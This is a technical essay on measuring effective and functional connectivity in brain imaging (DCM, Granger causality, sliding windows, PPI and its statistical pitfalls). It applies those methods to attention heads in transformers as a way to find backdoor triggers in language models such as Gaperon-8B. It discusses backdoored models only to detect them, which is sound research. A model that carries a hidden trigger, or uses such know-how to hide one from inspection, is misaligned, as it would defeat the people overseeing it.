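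Fales, Song and Lazar (2026), in *An MCMC-Based Method for Dynamic Causal Modeling of Effective Connectivity*, simulated five-minute functional MRI scans of two regions. The standard software's 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time, even when the software's assumptions were correct. This fell to 49% when the data came from a simpler model of blood flow, and to 36% if the task also changed a self-connection. The predicted signal was still almost as close to the true signal as when the assumptions were correct, so a good fit doesn't guarantee correct connections either.

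The researchers' own method uses a slower sampling procedure that doesn't assume the posterior is a bell curve. Its intervals contained the true value about 96% of the time when its assumptions were correct, and 64% to 75% of the time when they were wrong. Better statistics solve part of the problem, but the results still depend on having the right model of the measurement.

Sometimes the data cannot determine which parameters produced the activity. *Dynamics-informed priors (DIP) for neural mass modelling* gives an example in which two different sets of parameters produce the same activity, and DCM finds one or the other depending on where the prior is centred.

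DCM is also a poor tool for exploration. Fales and colleagues call it "inherently confirmatory" because it cannot discover an interaction that the investigator left out. Researchers also rarely apply it to more than ten regions. Gaperon-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so an investigator who knows the trigger could use DCM only after narrowing the search to a handful of them. At that point, activation patching can test the connections directly.

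DCM has the same problem as PPI when the trigger is unknown, because someone has to supply the inputs u. *Dynamic Effective Connectivity using Physiologically informed Dynamic Causal Model with Recurrent Units* explains that DCM can model a connection that varies over time only if the investigator already knows the time course of the change and wants to estimate its size.

### Granger causality

Granger causality infers direction from timing. x Granger-causes y if the past of x and y together predicts y better than the past of y alone. Because this is a test of prediction, a common input can make it misleading. Suppose a third region sends the same random signal to x after one second and to y after two, and that x and y each have independent noise with the same variance as the signal. The value of x one second ago then reduces the variance of the prediction error for y by a quarter, although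 x has no effect on y. Including the third region in the regression corrects this, but only if the investigator has recorded it. In functional MRI, the blood may also respond sooner in one region than in another, which can reverse the apparent order of events. Some researchers concluded from Friston's 2009 article that nobody should use Granger causality on such data, but Friston (2011), in *Dynamic causal modeling and Granger causality*, wrote that this was not the intended conclusion.

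### Sliding windows and "states"

PPI and DCM both start from a known condition. When people rest in the scanner, there is no task to label, so researchers usually use dynamic functional connectivity, which tracks correlations between brain regions over short stretches of time.

The investigator chooses a time window, typically 30 to 120 seconds long, and calculates the correlation between every pair of regions over that window. The investigator then moves the window forward, often by a single image, and repeats the calculation. With 13 regions, each window gives 78 correlations.

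Next, a clustering algorithm, usually k-means, sorts the windows into groups with similar correlations. Researchers choose the number of groups, k. K-means starts with k provisional patterns, assigns each window to the closest pattern, replaces each pattern with the average of its windows, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Researchers call the final patterns "states" and report how long each person spends in each one.

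No step requires a label, so the method can be used to search for a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. But k-means always returns k groups, even if the connections never changed.

A sliding window has to be short enough to catch brief states but long enough to contain the data needed for an accurate correlation. In *How Sensitive Are Conventional MEG Functional Connectivity Metrics With Sliding Windows*, Liuzzi, Quinn and colleagues (2019) simulated magnetic recordings of brain activity in which the true connectivity switched between states. The estimates varied more when connectivity changed than when it was constant. They followed the changes reasonably well when states lasted around three seconds, but poorly when states lasted around an eighth of a second, and a cleaner signal helped only moderately.

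### How much data a window needs

*Challenges in the measurement and interpretation of dynamic functional connectivity* (Laumann, Snyder and Gratton, 2024) surveyed 204 articles from 2022 and early 2023. Of these, 78.7% used sliding windows, and the median amount of data was 8 minutes per person.

The researchers simulated pairs of signals with a constant correlation and the same frequencies as real scans. With less than two minutes of data, they could not distinguish a true correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.7, because the ranges of likely estimates overlapped. Distinguishing 0.1 from 0.3 required about 50 minutes of data.

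The blood signal changes slowly, so successive images largely repeat each other. Separating 0.1 from 0.3 takes about 350 independent observations, by the formula for the standard error of z in the previous section. If 50 minutes of scanning are equivalent to 350 independent observations, each minute is equivalent to about seven, however many images the scanner takes.

With seven observations, the standard error of z is 0.5. A connection with a constant correlation of 0.3 would give estimates from roughly −0.6 to 0.9 in one-minute windows. On a graph, the connection would appear to keep emerging, vanishing and reversing.

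Measuring how much a correlation varies is harder still, because higher-order statistics need more data to reach the same reliability. The order of a statistic is the number of signal values multiplied together in each of its terms. An average is first-order, a correlation is second-order because it multiplies two signals, and the variance of a correlation is fourth-order because it squares that product.

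Suppose the true correlation alternates between 0.2 and 0.4. In terms of z, this change has a variance of about 0.012, while the sampling error in one-minute windows has a variance of 0.25. Only about 5% of the variation between windows would reflect a change in the connection.

In a language model, each prompt can count as an independent observation, so about 350 prompts would provide as much information about a correlation as 50 minutes of brain scanning.

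But even with more data, researchers cannot tell what caused a change. A third of supposedly awake participants with their eyes closed enter light sleep within three minutes, and sleep alters correlations across the brain. Only 8% of the studies in the survey monitored how awake people were. A real change between windows may reflect drowsiness, head movement or breathing rather than what the person was thinking.

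### Are stationary null models fair?

Researchers compare the recording with a null model to test whether correlations vary more than chance would produce. The null model here is artificial data that resemble the recording but have a constant correlation structure. A process is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over time.

In *Assessment of dynamic functional connectivity in resting-state fMRI*, Savva, Mitsis and Matsopoulos (2019) made such data in two ways. Phase randomisation splits each region's signal into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount, and adds the waves back together. It applies the same shifts to every region, which preserves the average correlations between regions but scrambles the timing of any changes in them. The autoregressive method fits a model that predicts each region's activity from the recent past of all the regions,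 then runs the model forward with randomly reordered prediction errors. The researchers made 250 artificial copies of each person's data with each method. A connection counts as dynamic if it varies more in the real recording than in nearly all the copies.

Real recordings often give little more evidence of changing connections than the artificial ones. In an earlier study, Laumann and others compared real scans to random noise that had the same frequencies and average correlations. Clustering found "states" in the noise that were almost indistinguishable from those in the scans. Finding states is therefore very weak evidence that any connection changed.

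Miller, Abrol and colleagues (2018) argue in *Resting-State fMRI Dynamics and Null Models* that this comparison is unfair. A waking brain constantly shifts between thoughts, feelings and perceptions, so a recording of it always contains these shifts. Artificial data that closely imitate the recording may contain the same patterns. When the researchers generated random noise with a narrow range of frequencies, individual samples had clear quiet and active periods, even though a stationary process produced them.

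They also describe a signal whose three thirds differ in average, variance and frequency. If each copy of this signal starts at a random point and wraps around at the end, every time point has the same statistics across copies, so the process is stationary even though each copy changes at least twice. Failing to reject a stationary null model therefore doesn't prove that nothing changed. A rejection can also result from a non-linear signal rather than a change in connectivity, because the null models that Savva and colleagues used assume linearity as well as stationarity.

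The two sides are partly answering different questions. Miller and colleagues assume that brain activity changes and ask how, while Laumann and colleagues ask whether correlations vary across windows more than they would if the underlying structure were constant. Laumann and colleagues have the better case when the claim is that a particular connection changed, because anyone making that claim should be able to rule out sampling error.

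Still, the objection about stationarity applies to backdoors. If a trigger appears at random in one prompt in a thousand, each prompt has the same chance of containing it, so the stream of prompts is stationary. The process would remain stationary even if a connection changed every time the trigger appeared.

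## When do task-connectivity methods report changes that are not there?

A constant connection can appear to change when it is measured in a short sliding window, because the window contains too little data. More data corrects this error. But a method can also report a false change because the task altered something other than the connection, such as the average activity of two regions, and more data then only makes the false result more statistically significant.

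### Three apparent changes, in numbers

Suppose two unrelated signals each have a variance of 1, and a condition that is present half the time adds 5 to both. This adds 6.25 to the variance of each signal, and because the signals change together, their covariance is also 6.25. The correlation over the whole recording is 6.25/7.25 = 0.86, although neither signal affects the other. *Measuring functional connectivity using MEG* warns that this effect, called co-activation, also affects magnetic recordings of the brain.

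PPI corrects this error because the regression has a column for the condition. The coefficient b2 is 5 and b3 is zero.

A change in variance can also look like a change in a connection, as it did for heads A and C. If y = 0.5x plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, doubling the standard deviation of x from 1 to 2 raises the correlation from 0.45 to 0.71, but PPI again gives b3 = 0. *Task-evoked activity quenches neural correlations and variability across cortical areas* found that tasks reduced both the variability of brain activity and the correlations between regions. A weaker correlation during a task may therefore reflect less variable activity rather than a weaker connection.

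However, PPI handles a change in variance only if the recording of the seed is accurate. Suppose x is recorded with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The fitted slope is then too shallow: 0.25 when the true x has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.4 when it has a standard deviation of 2. PPI would give b3 = 0.15 for a connection that didn't change. Researchers can read a transformer's activity exactly, but reducing a head's output, which is a vector, to a single number could introduce a similar error.

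PPI does not correct for curvature. Suppose y = x² in both conditions, and the task raises the average of x from 1 to 3. PPI fits a straight line in each condition. If x varies symmetrically around its average, the slope of that line is twice the average, so it rises from 2 to 6 and b3 is 4. Adding a column for x² would bring b3 to zero, but the investigator has to know which curve to add. Curvature is likely in the brain because neurons respond weakly to low input, steeply to moderate input and hardly any more once they saturate. *From correlation to communication* simulated two regions with this kind of response. It held the average input fixed for simplicity and noted that changing it would have a non-linear effect on the scanner signal.

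The table summarises the examples, with a standard deviation of 1 for x in the last row.

| What the task does | Correlation | b3 in PPI | Does PPI correct the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 to two unrelated signals | 0 within each condition, 0.86 overall | 0 | Yes |
| Doubles the spread of x | Rises from 0.45 to 0.71 | 0 | Yes, if the recording of x has no noise |
| Raises the average of x from 1 to 3, where y = x² | Rises from 0.82 to 0.97 | 4 | No |

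Whether the last row is a false positive depends on what the investigator claims. Increasing x by one unit raises y by 3 if x starts at 1, and by 7 if x starts at 3. Perturbing x in an experiment would therefore confirm the PPI result that the effect of x has grown. But the task changed only the level of x, not the rule connecting x to y. If a trigger did this to two attention heads, the investigator should look for whatever raised the first head's activity, not for something that acts on the connection.

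### Removing the average response

A single task column removes co-activation only if the response has the same shape as the column. Suppose a task raises two unrelated signals by 6 in the first half of each block and by 4 in the second half. The column can subtract only the average, 5, which leaves +1 and then −1 in both signals. If each signal also has independent variation with a variance of 1, their correlation during the task is 0.5. PPI gives b3 = 0.5, although neither signal affects the other.

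A finite impulse response (FIR) model avoids this by using a separate column for each time point after the start of a trial or block, so it can fit an average response of any shape. The investigator subtracts the fitted response from each region's signal, then estimates connectivity from what is left.

In 2019 Cole and colleagues simulated 300 brain regions and found that activation alone substantially inflated estimates of connectivity during a task. Most standard ways of subtracting the average response did not remove the inflation, but methods that estimated the shape of the response from the data removed it and preserved the real changes in connectivity. Real scans showed the same inflation, for both PPI and correlation.

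Some researchers have since stopped using PPI for this reason. *The Brain's Topographical Organization Shapes Dynamic Interaction Patterns That Support Flexible Behavior* used an FIR model with about five time points per trial for its language tasks, then correlated the remaining signals. Others keep PPI but make its task columns more flexible. *Amyloid-beta relates to default and attention network connectivity during working memory retrieval* split a memory task into three phases at three difficulty levels. It gave each of the nine combinations its own task columns and interaction term, and let the shape of the average response vary.

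Researchers disagree about whether removing the average response is necessary. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* found that removing it made little difference to its results, and describes "substantial confusion and debate" about how to process such scans. But a small effect in one dataset is weak evidence against the practice, because the inflation depends on how strongly the task activates the regions.

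An FIR model removes only the average response across trials. If two regions both respond more strongly on some trials than on others, perhaps because the person is more alert, that shared variation remains and still looks like a connection.

### A benchmark with known connections

Masharipov and colleagues compared the methods on simulated scans to find out which reported changes are false. They reproduced the earlier model by Cole and colleagues and found that, without added noise, its activity settled at a constant value, whereas real neurons oscillate. Their own model has 100 regions, each with separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, and its activity oscillates about 40 times a second.

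The regions form four groups. At rest, the strong connections are within groups. Task A strengthens the connections between groups 1 and 2 and between groups 3 and 4, while task B strengthens those between groups 1 and 4 and between groups 2 and 3. The researchers added co-activations, converted the activity into a blood signal and added scanner noise. By default, the standard deviation of the noise was 2.5 times that of the signal, and each experiment had 100 simulated participants.

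They scored each method on two measures:

sensitivity = changed connections detected / all changed connections

specificity = unchanged connections reported as unchanged / all unchanged connections

Specificity is therefore 100% minus the false-positive rate.

The researchers ran a version in which task A activated groups 1 and 3, task B activated groups 2 and 4, and no connection changed. Any reported difference between the tasks was therefore a false positive. The original form of PPI found significant differences in connectivity between all the regions. Generalised PPI, which has a separate column for each task, found none.

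The original form failed because it codes task A as +1, task B as −1 and rest as 0 in a single column. Suppose task A, task B and rest each take up a third of the scans, and task A adds 5 to two unrelated signals while task B leaves them at their resting level. One column cannot fit a signal that rises in A without falling in B. The interaction term absorbs part of the error, and its coefficient, b3, is 0.47 for signals with a variance of 1. With a separate column for each task, the regression fits the average for each task and for rest exactly, and both interactions are zero.

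Generalised PPI passed this test only with deconvolution, the step that estimates neural activity from the blood signal. Masharipov and colleagues report that without it, as in the FSL and CONN packages, generalised PPI does not protect against co-activation. First removing the average response with an FIR model solved the problem for the original form of PPI and substantially improved the specificity of generalised PPI without deconvolution. After this step, the methods' accuracy no longer depended on the strength of the co-activations, which ranged from one fifth to five times that of the signal of interest.

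Generalised PPI with deconvolution succeeded in simulations, which seems to conflict with the inflation that Cole and colleagues found. But the simulated co-activations switched on and off with the task, a pattern that a regression with on-off task columns fits well. Real responses have less predictable shapes, so it is safer to remove the average response before using any form of PPI.

Correlational PPI failed in a different way. Its estimate of the difference in connectivity between tasks A and B correlated at 0.96 with the sum of connectivity in the two tasks, and its strongest 10% of connections were those already present at rest. This agrees with the algebra given earlier.

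The remaining methods differed mainly in sensitivity. Averaged over noise levels, deconvolution raised the sensitivity of generalised PPI by 27 percentage points when tasks alternated in 20-second blocks, and by 38 points when the tasks consisted of one-second events. Skipping deconvolution for slow blocks, as Di and Biswal suggested, may therefore miss real effects. In the block design, comparing the correlations in the two tasks was 30 points less sensitive than generalised PPI with deconvolution.

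For brief events, the sensitivity of beta-series correlation depended on how the investigator estimated the response to each trial. The original version puts all trials into one regression. A later version fits a separate regression for each trial, with one column for that trial and others that pool the remaining trials. The later version was 41 points more sensitive, which made it about as sensitive as generalised PPI. Generalised PPI was 5.5 points more sensitive than the later version when events were two seconds apart, and 4 points less sensitive when they were 12 seconds apart.

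Faster scanning helped even more. When the scanner took an image every 0.7 seconds instead of every 2 seconds, with the same total scan time, both methods detected every changed connection.

The researchers also tested whether PPI can recover the direction of a change. When noise was low, scans were long and every region had the same blood response, generalised PPI got all the directions right in the group average, but no single connection passed the significance threshold. When scans were shorter and noisier and blood responses varied, it could hardly identify directions.

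### The centring error

Deconvolution makes PPI more sensitive, but it can also produce false changes if the investigator doesn't subtract the mean from the task column. Di and colleagues showed in 2017 that an uncentred task column adds a constant multiple of the seed's estimated activity to the interaction term. Because deconvolution is imperfect, this addition doesn't quite match the seed column, so b1 doesn't account for all of it. As a result, b3 partly reflects the seed's ordinary correlations with other regions, in a pattern that resembles connectivity at rest.

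He, Tahayori and colleagues (2025), in *Common pitfalls during model specification in psychophysiological interaction analysis*, reanalysed their 201 scans of people judging rhymes and slash patterns. Without centring, significant interactions spread far beyond the areas found in the original analysis. They even appeared at the seed, which is a clear sign of error because a region cannot change its connection with itself.

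An analysis that shows no interaction at the seed can still be wrong. The researchers also found that a common software package mistakenly adjusts twice for the similarity between successive scans, once when it extracts the seed's signal and again when it fits the regression. Undoing the first adjustment removed the false interaction at the seed, but the widespread false interactions remained until the researchers also centred the task column.

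The error is also easy to miss in studies that compare two groups. In the same data, people with seizure disorders and healthy people both had widespread false interactions. Comparing the groups largely cancelled these out, but it left a few false differences that did not look suspicious.

The researchers judged that 16 of 164 PPI papers published between 2018 and 2022 were likely to contain the centring error and 82 were unlikely to contain it. The other 66 gave too little information to tell. The standard SPM software now centres the task column by default, but a popular toolbox for generalised PPI, last updated in 2014, does not.

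The error is worse when the two conditions have unequal numbers of trials. Masharipov and colleagues simulated an experiment with 32 trials in one condition and 96 in the other. Without centring, the original form of PPI reported changes within the four groups of regions, where nothing had changed. These false effects would have cancelled if the conditions had had equal numbers of trials. Generalised PPI avoided the error in this comparison even without centring.

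### Thousands of tests

Even an unbiased test produces false positives if researchers run it often enough. At a threshold of p < 0.05, about 5% of unchanged connections appear to change by chance. 100 regions form 4,950 pairs, so testing every pair would produce about 250 false changes if no connection changed.

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and tested 8,064 small volumes, called voxels, for a response. At a threshold of p < 0.001, chance alone should produce about 8 responses. They found 16, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. None remained after they corrected for the number of tests.

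Two kinds of correction are common. One limits the family-wise error rate, the chance of getting any false positive. The simplest correction of this kind divides the threshold by the number of tests, which for the salmon gives 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. The other kind limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported effects that are false. It is less strict and detects more real effects.

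In smaller studies, a larger share of the reported changes is likely to be false. He and colleagues estimate that a study needs at least 52 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a typical PPI effect. The most common sample size in the papers they reviewed was 23, which gives a chance of about 45%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 connections really changed and the threshold is p < 0.05. About 45 of the 900 unchanged connections would pass the threshold by chance. A study with 52 participants would also detect about 80 real changes, so 36% of its findings would be false. With 23 participants, it would detect only about 45 real changes, so half of its findings would be false.

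Drakesmith, Caeyenberghs and colleagues (2015), in *Overcoming the effects of false positives and threshold bias*, added false connections to a map of the brain's nerve fibres. A single false connection was enough to significantly alter four common measures used to summarise a whole network. Deleting weak connections reduced this effect but biased the measures.

Neighbouring voxels resemble one another, so researchers often test clusters instead of single voxels. They mark every voxel that passes an initial threshold, then test whether any group of adjacent marked voxels is larger than expected by chance. In 2016 Eklund and colleagues checked this procedure on resting scans from 499 healthy people. They analysed the scans as if the participants had been doing a task, so any significant group result was false. The false-positive rate should have been 5%, but it was as high as 70% in common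 software packages.

The 2016 paper originally said that its results called some 40,000 studies into question. The researchers later withdrew that figure in a correction, but did not change the high error rates they had reported. One of them estimated that about 3,500 studies were seriously affected.

Researchers still disagreed about the cause. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* attributes the inflated error rates to initial thresholds too low for the software's approximation to work, and treats p = 0.001 as usually strict enough. *Cluster failure revisited* found the same inflated rates with new artificial tasks. It attributes them to similarities between distant voxels, which also occur in scans of inanimate test objects, and to smoothness that varies across the brain. These explanations are compatible, since a low initial threshold produces large clusters,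 for which wrong assumptions about distant voxels matter more. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) point out in *Cluster failure* that the result also depends heavily on the voxel size researchers choose when aligning scans from different people.

A permutation test avoids most of these assumptions. The investigator shuffles the condition labels many times, repeats the analysis and records the largest cluster each time. A cluster in the unshuffled data is significant if it is larger than 95% of the recorded clusters. *Reply to Chen et al* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) found that the standard methods made even more errors when testing for both increases and decreases than when testing for only one, whereas methods like permutation worked equally well in both cases. This favours permutation for PPI, since a task can strengthen or weaken a connection.

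Thresholding practice has improved slowly. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* examined 388 studies, of which 270 tested clusters. About 53% of those 270 used an initial threshold looser than 0.001 or didn't report one, down from around 61% in an earlier survey.

These corrections don't remove bias. The original form of PPI reported changes between all the regions in the benchmark, and those false positives had passed a false-discovery correction at 0.001. Permutation has the same weakness, because shuffling the condition labels removes any co-activation along with any change in connectivity, so a significant result could come from either. To test for a change in connectivity alone, the investigator has to subtract each region's average response in each condition before shuffling.

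## What counts as a connection inside a language model?

Researchers use the word "connection" for three different quantities in a language model: the capacity set by the weights, the correlation between two components' activity, and the local influence of one component on another. Capacity is the same for every prompt because a trained model's weights are fixed, but the other two can vary with the prompt. A trigger can therefore change how much one attention head affects another without changing the weights that connect them.

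### Capacity

Capacity measures how well the directions one component writes to in the residual stream match the directions a later component reads from. Suppose head A writes along (1, 0) and head C reads along (0.6, 0.8). For each unit A writes, C picks up 0.6. If C read along (0, 1) instead, it would pick up nothing from A, however active A was.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calculates this for every pair of components in a model:

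capacity = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

The earlier component writes through the matrix W, the later one reads through the matrix R, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. If the two components have random orientations, its square averages 1/d, where d is the length of the residual stream vector. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with d = 768, the result expected by chance is about 0.04. Across seven trained models, 70% to 89% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance, some matching better and others worse. Before training, nearly all pairs were at chance.

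A head reads the stream through its queries, keys and values, so each pair of heads has three capacities. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that such scores barely distinguished heads known to interact in GPT-2 small from random pairs. The difference became clear only when they split each head's matrix into 64 one-dimensional channels. One channel of head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) matched head 9.9 far better than the other 63 did. However, Wang recovered a known connection from whole-head scores, so splitting heads into channels isn't always necessary.

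A connection can have high capacity without the model using it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer in which the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Connections like this arise because the residual stream carries far more connections than it has dimensions. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output hardly changed the model's performance, and a large weight did not reliably indicate a useful connection.

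### Correlation

Correlation between components corresponds to functional connectivity in brain research, and it can agree with capacity. Wang found that pairs of neurons in GPT-2's MLP blocks with a capacity of at least 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31 on ordinary text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. But two heads can also correlate because an earlier component drives both.

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested whether correlated heads form circuits. For each of 2,000 prompts, Xu recorded the largest attention weight that each head gave to any position, then grouped heads whose largest weights tended to be high on the same prompts. Xu then tested whether switching off one group did more damage than switching off random groups of the same size. It did in two ordinary models with about a billion parameters. In a mixture-of-experts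 model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, switching off the group improved the predictions, even though the grouping had matched known types of head better than chance.

One of the successes is less convincing because the model predicted the right token on only 1% of prompts before Xu switched anything off, so its accuracy could barely fall. The failure alone shows that correlated heads are only candidates for a circuit.

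### Local influence

Local influence is the change in a later component's output per unit of a small change in an earlier one's, averaged over prompts of one kind:

influence of A on C in condition p = average of ∂c/∂a over prompts in condition p

This derivative is the closest match to effective connectivity, and it is the quantity to compare when testing whether a trigger changes A's effect on C. An investigator can calculate it directly or approximate it with pushes, as Mohapatra and Bassett do, using two standard deviations in each direction along a fixed line.

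Three parts of a transformer make this quantity depend on the prompt.

**Attention.** Suppose C would gain 2 units for each unit of a if it gave all its attention to the position where A wrote. On an ordinary coding question, C gives that position 25% of its attention, so A's influence is 0.5. If the trigger raises the share to 75%, the influence becomes 1.5, the same change as in the earlier example.

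A can also affect where C attends. The attention score is a query multiplied by a key. If A adds a to the key, and the trigger raises the query from 0 to 2, then A adds 2a to the score with the trigger and nothing without it. PPI also forms its interaction term by multiplying two signals, so transformers have this kind of interaction built in.

**Normalisation.** Before a block reads the residual stream, most transformers divide the vector by its overall size. If the trigger makes some component write a vector large enough to double the size of the stream, everything else in the stream shrinks by half when C reads it. A's influence on C then falls by about half, although the trigger does not affect A itself.

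A nonlinearity can make the connection between A and C depend on the trigger. Suppose a neuron between them outputs zero when its input is negative and passes on a positive input unchanged. If the trigger moves the neuron's input from −1 to +1, a small change in A reaches C through the neuron only when the trigger is present.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) deal with this dependence by working on one prompt at a time. They fix the attention weights and normalisation at their values for that prompt, and replace the MLP blocks with a trained substitute made of more interpretable units, called features. The direct effects between features are then linear, so each has a definite strength. They liken the result to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and fails further away.

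Holding attention fixed can hide a trigger's role. In one of their examples, the model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. The word "National" appears to have almost no influence on the answer, and the researchers suspect it acts mainly by directing attention, which their method doesn't explain. If a trigger worked this way, the strength of the connection from A to C would differ between triggered and untriggered prompts, but the graph would not show that the trigger caused the difference.

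### When curvature produces a real change

In the earlier curvature example, where y = x² and PPI gave b3 = 4, the local influence of x on y did change. As the average of x rose from 1 to 3, the average of the derivative, 2x, rose from 2 to 6.

An investigator can check whether a trigger also acts on the connection itself by setting a to the same value with and without the trigger, changing it by the same amount in both cases, and comparing the responses. If the responses match, the trigger changes only the level of A's activity.

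Curvature can also make PPI show a change when local influence has not changed. The slope of a fitted line equals the average derivative if x has a normal distribution, but not in general. Suppose again that y = x², and x has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 both with and without the trigger. The derivative then averages 2 in both conditions. If x is distributed symmetrically without the trigger, the fitted slope is also 2. If the trigger makes x exponentially distributed, with many small values and a few large ones, the slope is 4. PPI then gives b3 = 2, when it should be 0 because the average derivative has not changed.

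### Mapping the brain method onto a model

| In a brain study | In a language model | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Attention head | The boundaries of a head are exact |
| Nerve fibres | Weights and the residual stream | The investigator can read every weight |
| Signal | One number calculated from a head's output | The full output is a vector |
| Trial | Prompt | Thousands are affordable |
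| Task condition | Trigger, control phrase or neither | The investigator can change only a few tokens |
| Time | Token position or layer | Neither is a close match |
| Participant | Model | There is usually only one |

Time is the least natural part of the mapping between brains and language models. Some studies treat successive tokens like successive brain scans and correlate heads' activity across them. For a PPI analysis, it is simpler to take one number per head from each prompt, which removes time. The order of computation still limits which connections are possible, because in a single pass through the model, a head can affect other heads only in later layers, at the same token position or later ones.

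Unlike brain scans, recordings of a language model's activity have no blood-flow delay or scanner noise, and the same prompt produces essentially the same activity every time. If there is an effect between A and C, the order of the layers determines its direction.

But a transformer has its own problems, the most serious of which is common input, because every head in a layer reads the same residual stream. Suppose two heads follow a signal s in the stream, and each also has independent variation with the same variance as s. Their correlation is 0.5, although neither affects the other. Controlling for s would reduce the correlation to zero, but in practice the investigator has only a rough measure of what the heads share. If half the variance of that measure is unrelated to s, controlling for it reduces the correlation only to 0.33.

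Attention heads and MLP blocks also have many unrelated roles, which is why Ameisen and colleagues chose features instead. Suppose A's activity is the sum of two independent features, and C responds to the first with a slope of 1 and doesn't respond to the second. If both features have a variance of 1, the slope of c on a is 0.5. If the trigger raises the variance of the first feature to 3, the slope rises to 0.75. PPI would show a changed connection, even though C responds to each feature as before.

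Reducing a vector to a single number loses information. The simplest choice is the length of the head's output, but (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have length 5 and push later heads in opposite directions. The same problem arises in GPT-2, which has a circuit for completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads in this circuit steer a later head away from one of the names. Merullo and colleagues found that one channel of head 8.10 does this by position. A push in one direction along the channel steers the later head away from the first name, and a push in the opposite direction steers it away from the second. The output along that channel could have the same length in both cases.

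### A PPI for two attention heads

An investigator could test whether a known trigger changes the effect of head A on a later head C by taking 400 coding questions and writing each in three versions: plain, with the control phrase and with the trigger. The model processes each version once, and the investigator records every head's output at the last token, just before the answer begins.

Next, the investigator reduces each output to a signed number by measuring it along a fixed direction. Mohapatra and Bassett use the direction in which average activity differs between two instructions, estimated from separate prompts. For a backdoor, the equivalent would be the direction in which average activity differs between triggered and control prompts. But A's number, a, would then closely track the presence of the trigger, and PPI loses power when the seed overlaps with the condition. For A, a better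 choice is probably the channel in which its weights best match C's, because that choice doesn't depend on the trigger.

The regression is

c = b0 + b1a + b2p + b3ap + b4q + b5aq + b6r + b7rp + b8rq + error

where p is 1 for prompts with the trigger, q is 1 for prompts with the control phrase, and r measures the common input, for example the size of the residual stream. On plain prompts the slope of c on a is b1. The trigger changes it by b3 and the control phrase by b5, so the investigator tests whether b3 − b5 differs from zero. The terms rp and rq allow the effect of the common input to differ between conditions too.

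The investigator should measure r where the stream enters A's layer. After that layer, the stream contains A's output, so adjusting for it would remove part of the effect under study. The stream entering C's layer completely determines what C does, so adjusting for all of it would leave no variation in C to explain.

The three versions of a question share most of their text, so the 1,200 runs are not independent. The standard errors have to be calculated with each question's three versions grouped as one unit.

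Estimating a slope from recordings, as PPI does, takes less computation than calculating the model's derivatives. PPI needs one ordinary pass per prompt, whereas calculating the derivatives takes a separate backward pass for each later head, about a thousand per prompt in Gaperon-8B. PPI therefore makes sense as a first screen. Measuring the derivative directly, or patching, can then test the few pairs that pass it.

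### Transformer Connectomics

*Transformer Connectomics* applies brain-network research methods to attention heads more fully than the other studies described here. It measures capacity and correlation but not local influence.

Its measure of capacity adds up ‖RW‖ for the queries, keys and values. Unlike Wang's measure, it does not divide by the size of the matrices, so a head with large weights scores highly with many partners. For correlation, it uses the length of each head's output at each token, over 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of varied text. The main version first removes the part of this signal that can be predicted from the size of the residual stream, much as brain researchers remove the average signal of the whole brain.

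This correction is probably too weak. The formula appears to use the stream as it enters the first layer, before any head has written to it. If so, it cannot capture what earlier layers contribute. Even with a better choice of layer, the correction would still reduce a vector with thousands of entries to a single number. Heads in the same layer still correlated strongly after the correction, which the researchers attribute to common input.

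The study compares its results with four null models, each generated 10,000 times:

- Phase randomisation of each head's signal separately, which destroys any relation between heads.
- Rewiring of the correlation network so that each head keeps its number of links, which tests whether the network's communities are stronger than chance.
- Shuffling of heads within each layer before calculating capacity.
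- Shuffling of role labels among the heads of a known circuit.

The first test was on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. In each layer, groups of four heads share key and value weights, so the researchers predicted in advance that heads in a group would resemble each other. The average absolute correlation was 0.36 between heads in the same group and 0.18 between heads in different groups of the same layer. An algorithm that sorts correlated heads into communities placed 79.5% of heads in the same community as most of their group, compared with 68.5% after shuffling.

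These results show that correlations reflect the model's design. Heads in the same layer cannot affect one another, so the correlation within a group is co-activation rather than influence between its members.

In the second test, the researchers checked whether correlations recover the GPT-2 circuit for the John and Mary task, which has 26 heads in seven roles. They calculated the correlations on general text, not on sentences about names. They then measured purity, the share of the circuit's heads that are in the community with the most heads of their role. Purity was 0.85 with plain correlations and 0.81 after the correction for common input. It was 0.70 in a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

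The effect is real but modest, because the gap is three or four heads. Purity is also lenient, since it would be 1 if every head fell into a single community. A stricter measure that rewards separating different roles was 0.37 to 0.41 for the trained model, 0.05 for random weights and about 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the role labels.

Depth may explain part of the agreement. The four heads whose output determines which name a later head avoids are all in layers 7 and 8, and heads in the same layer correlate because they share input, regardless of their function. Shuffling labels across the whole circuit does not control for this, so a better test would be to shuffle them only among heads at a similar depth.

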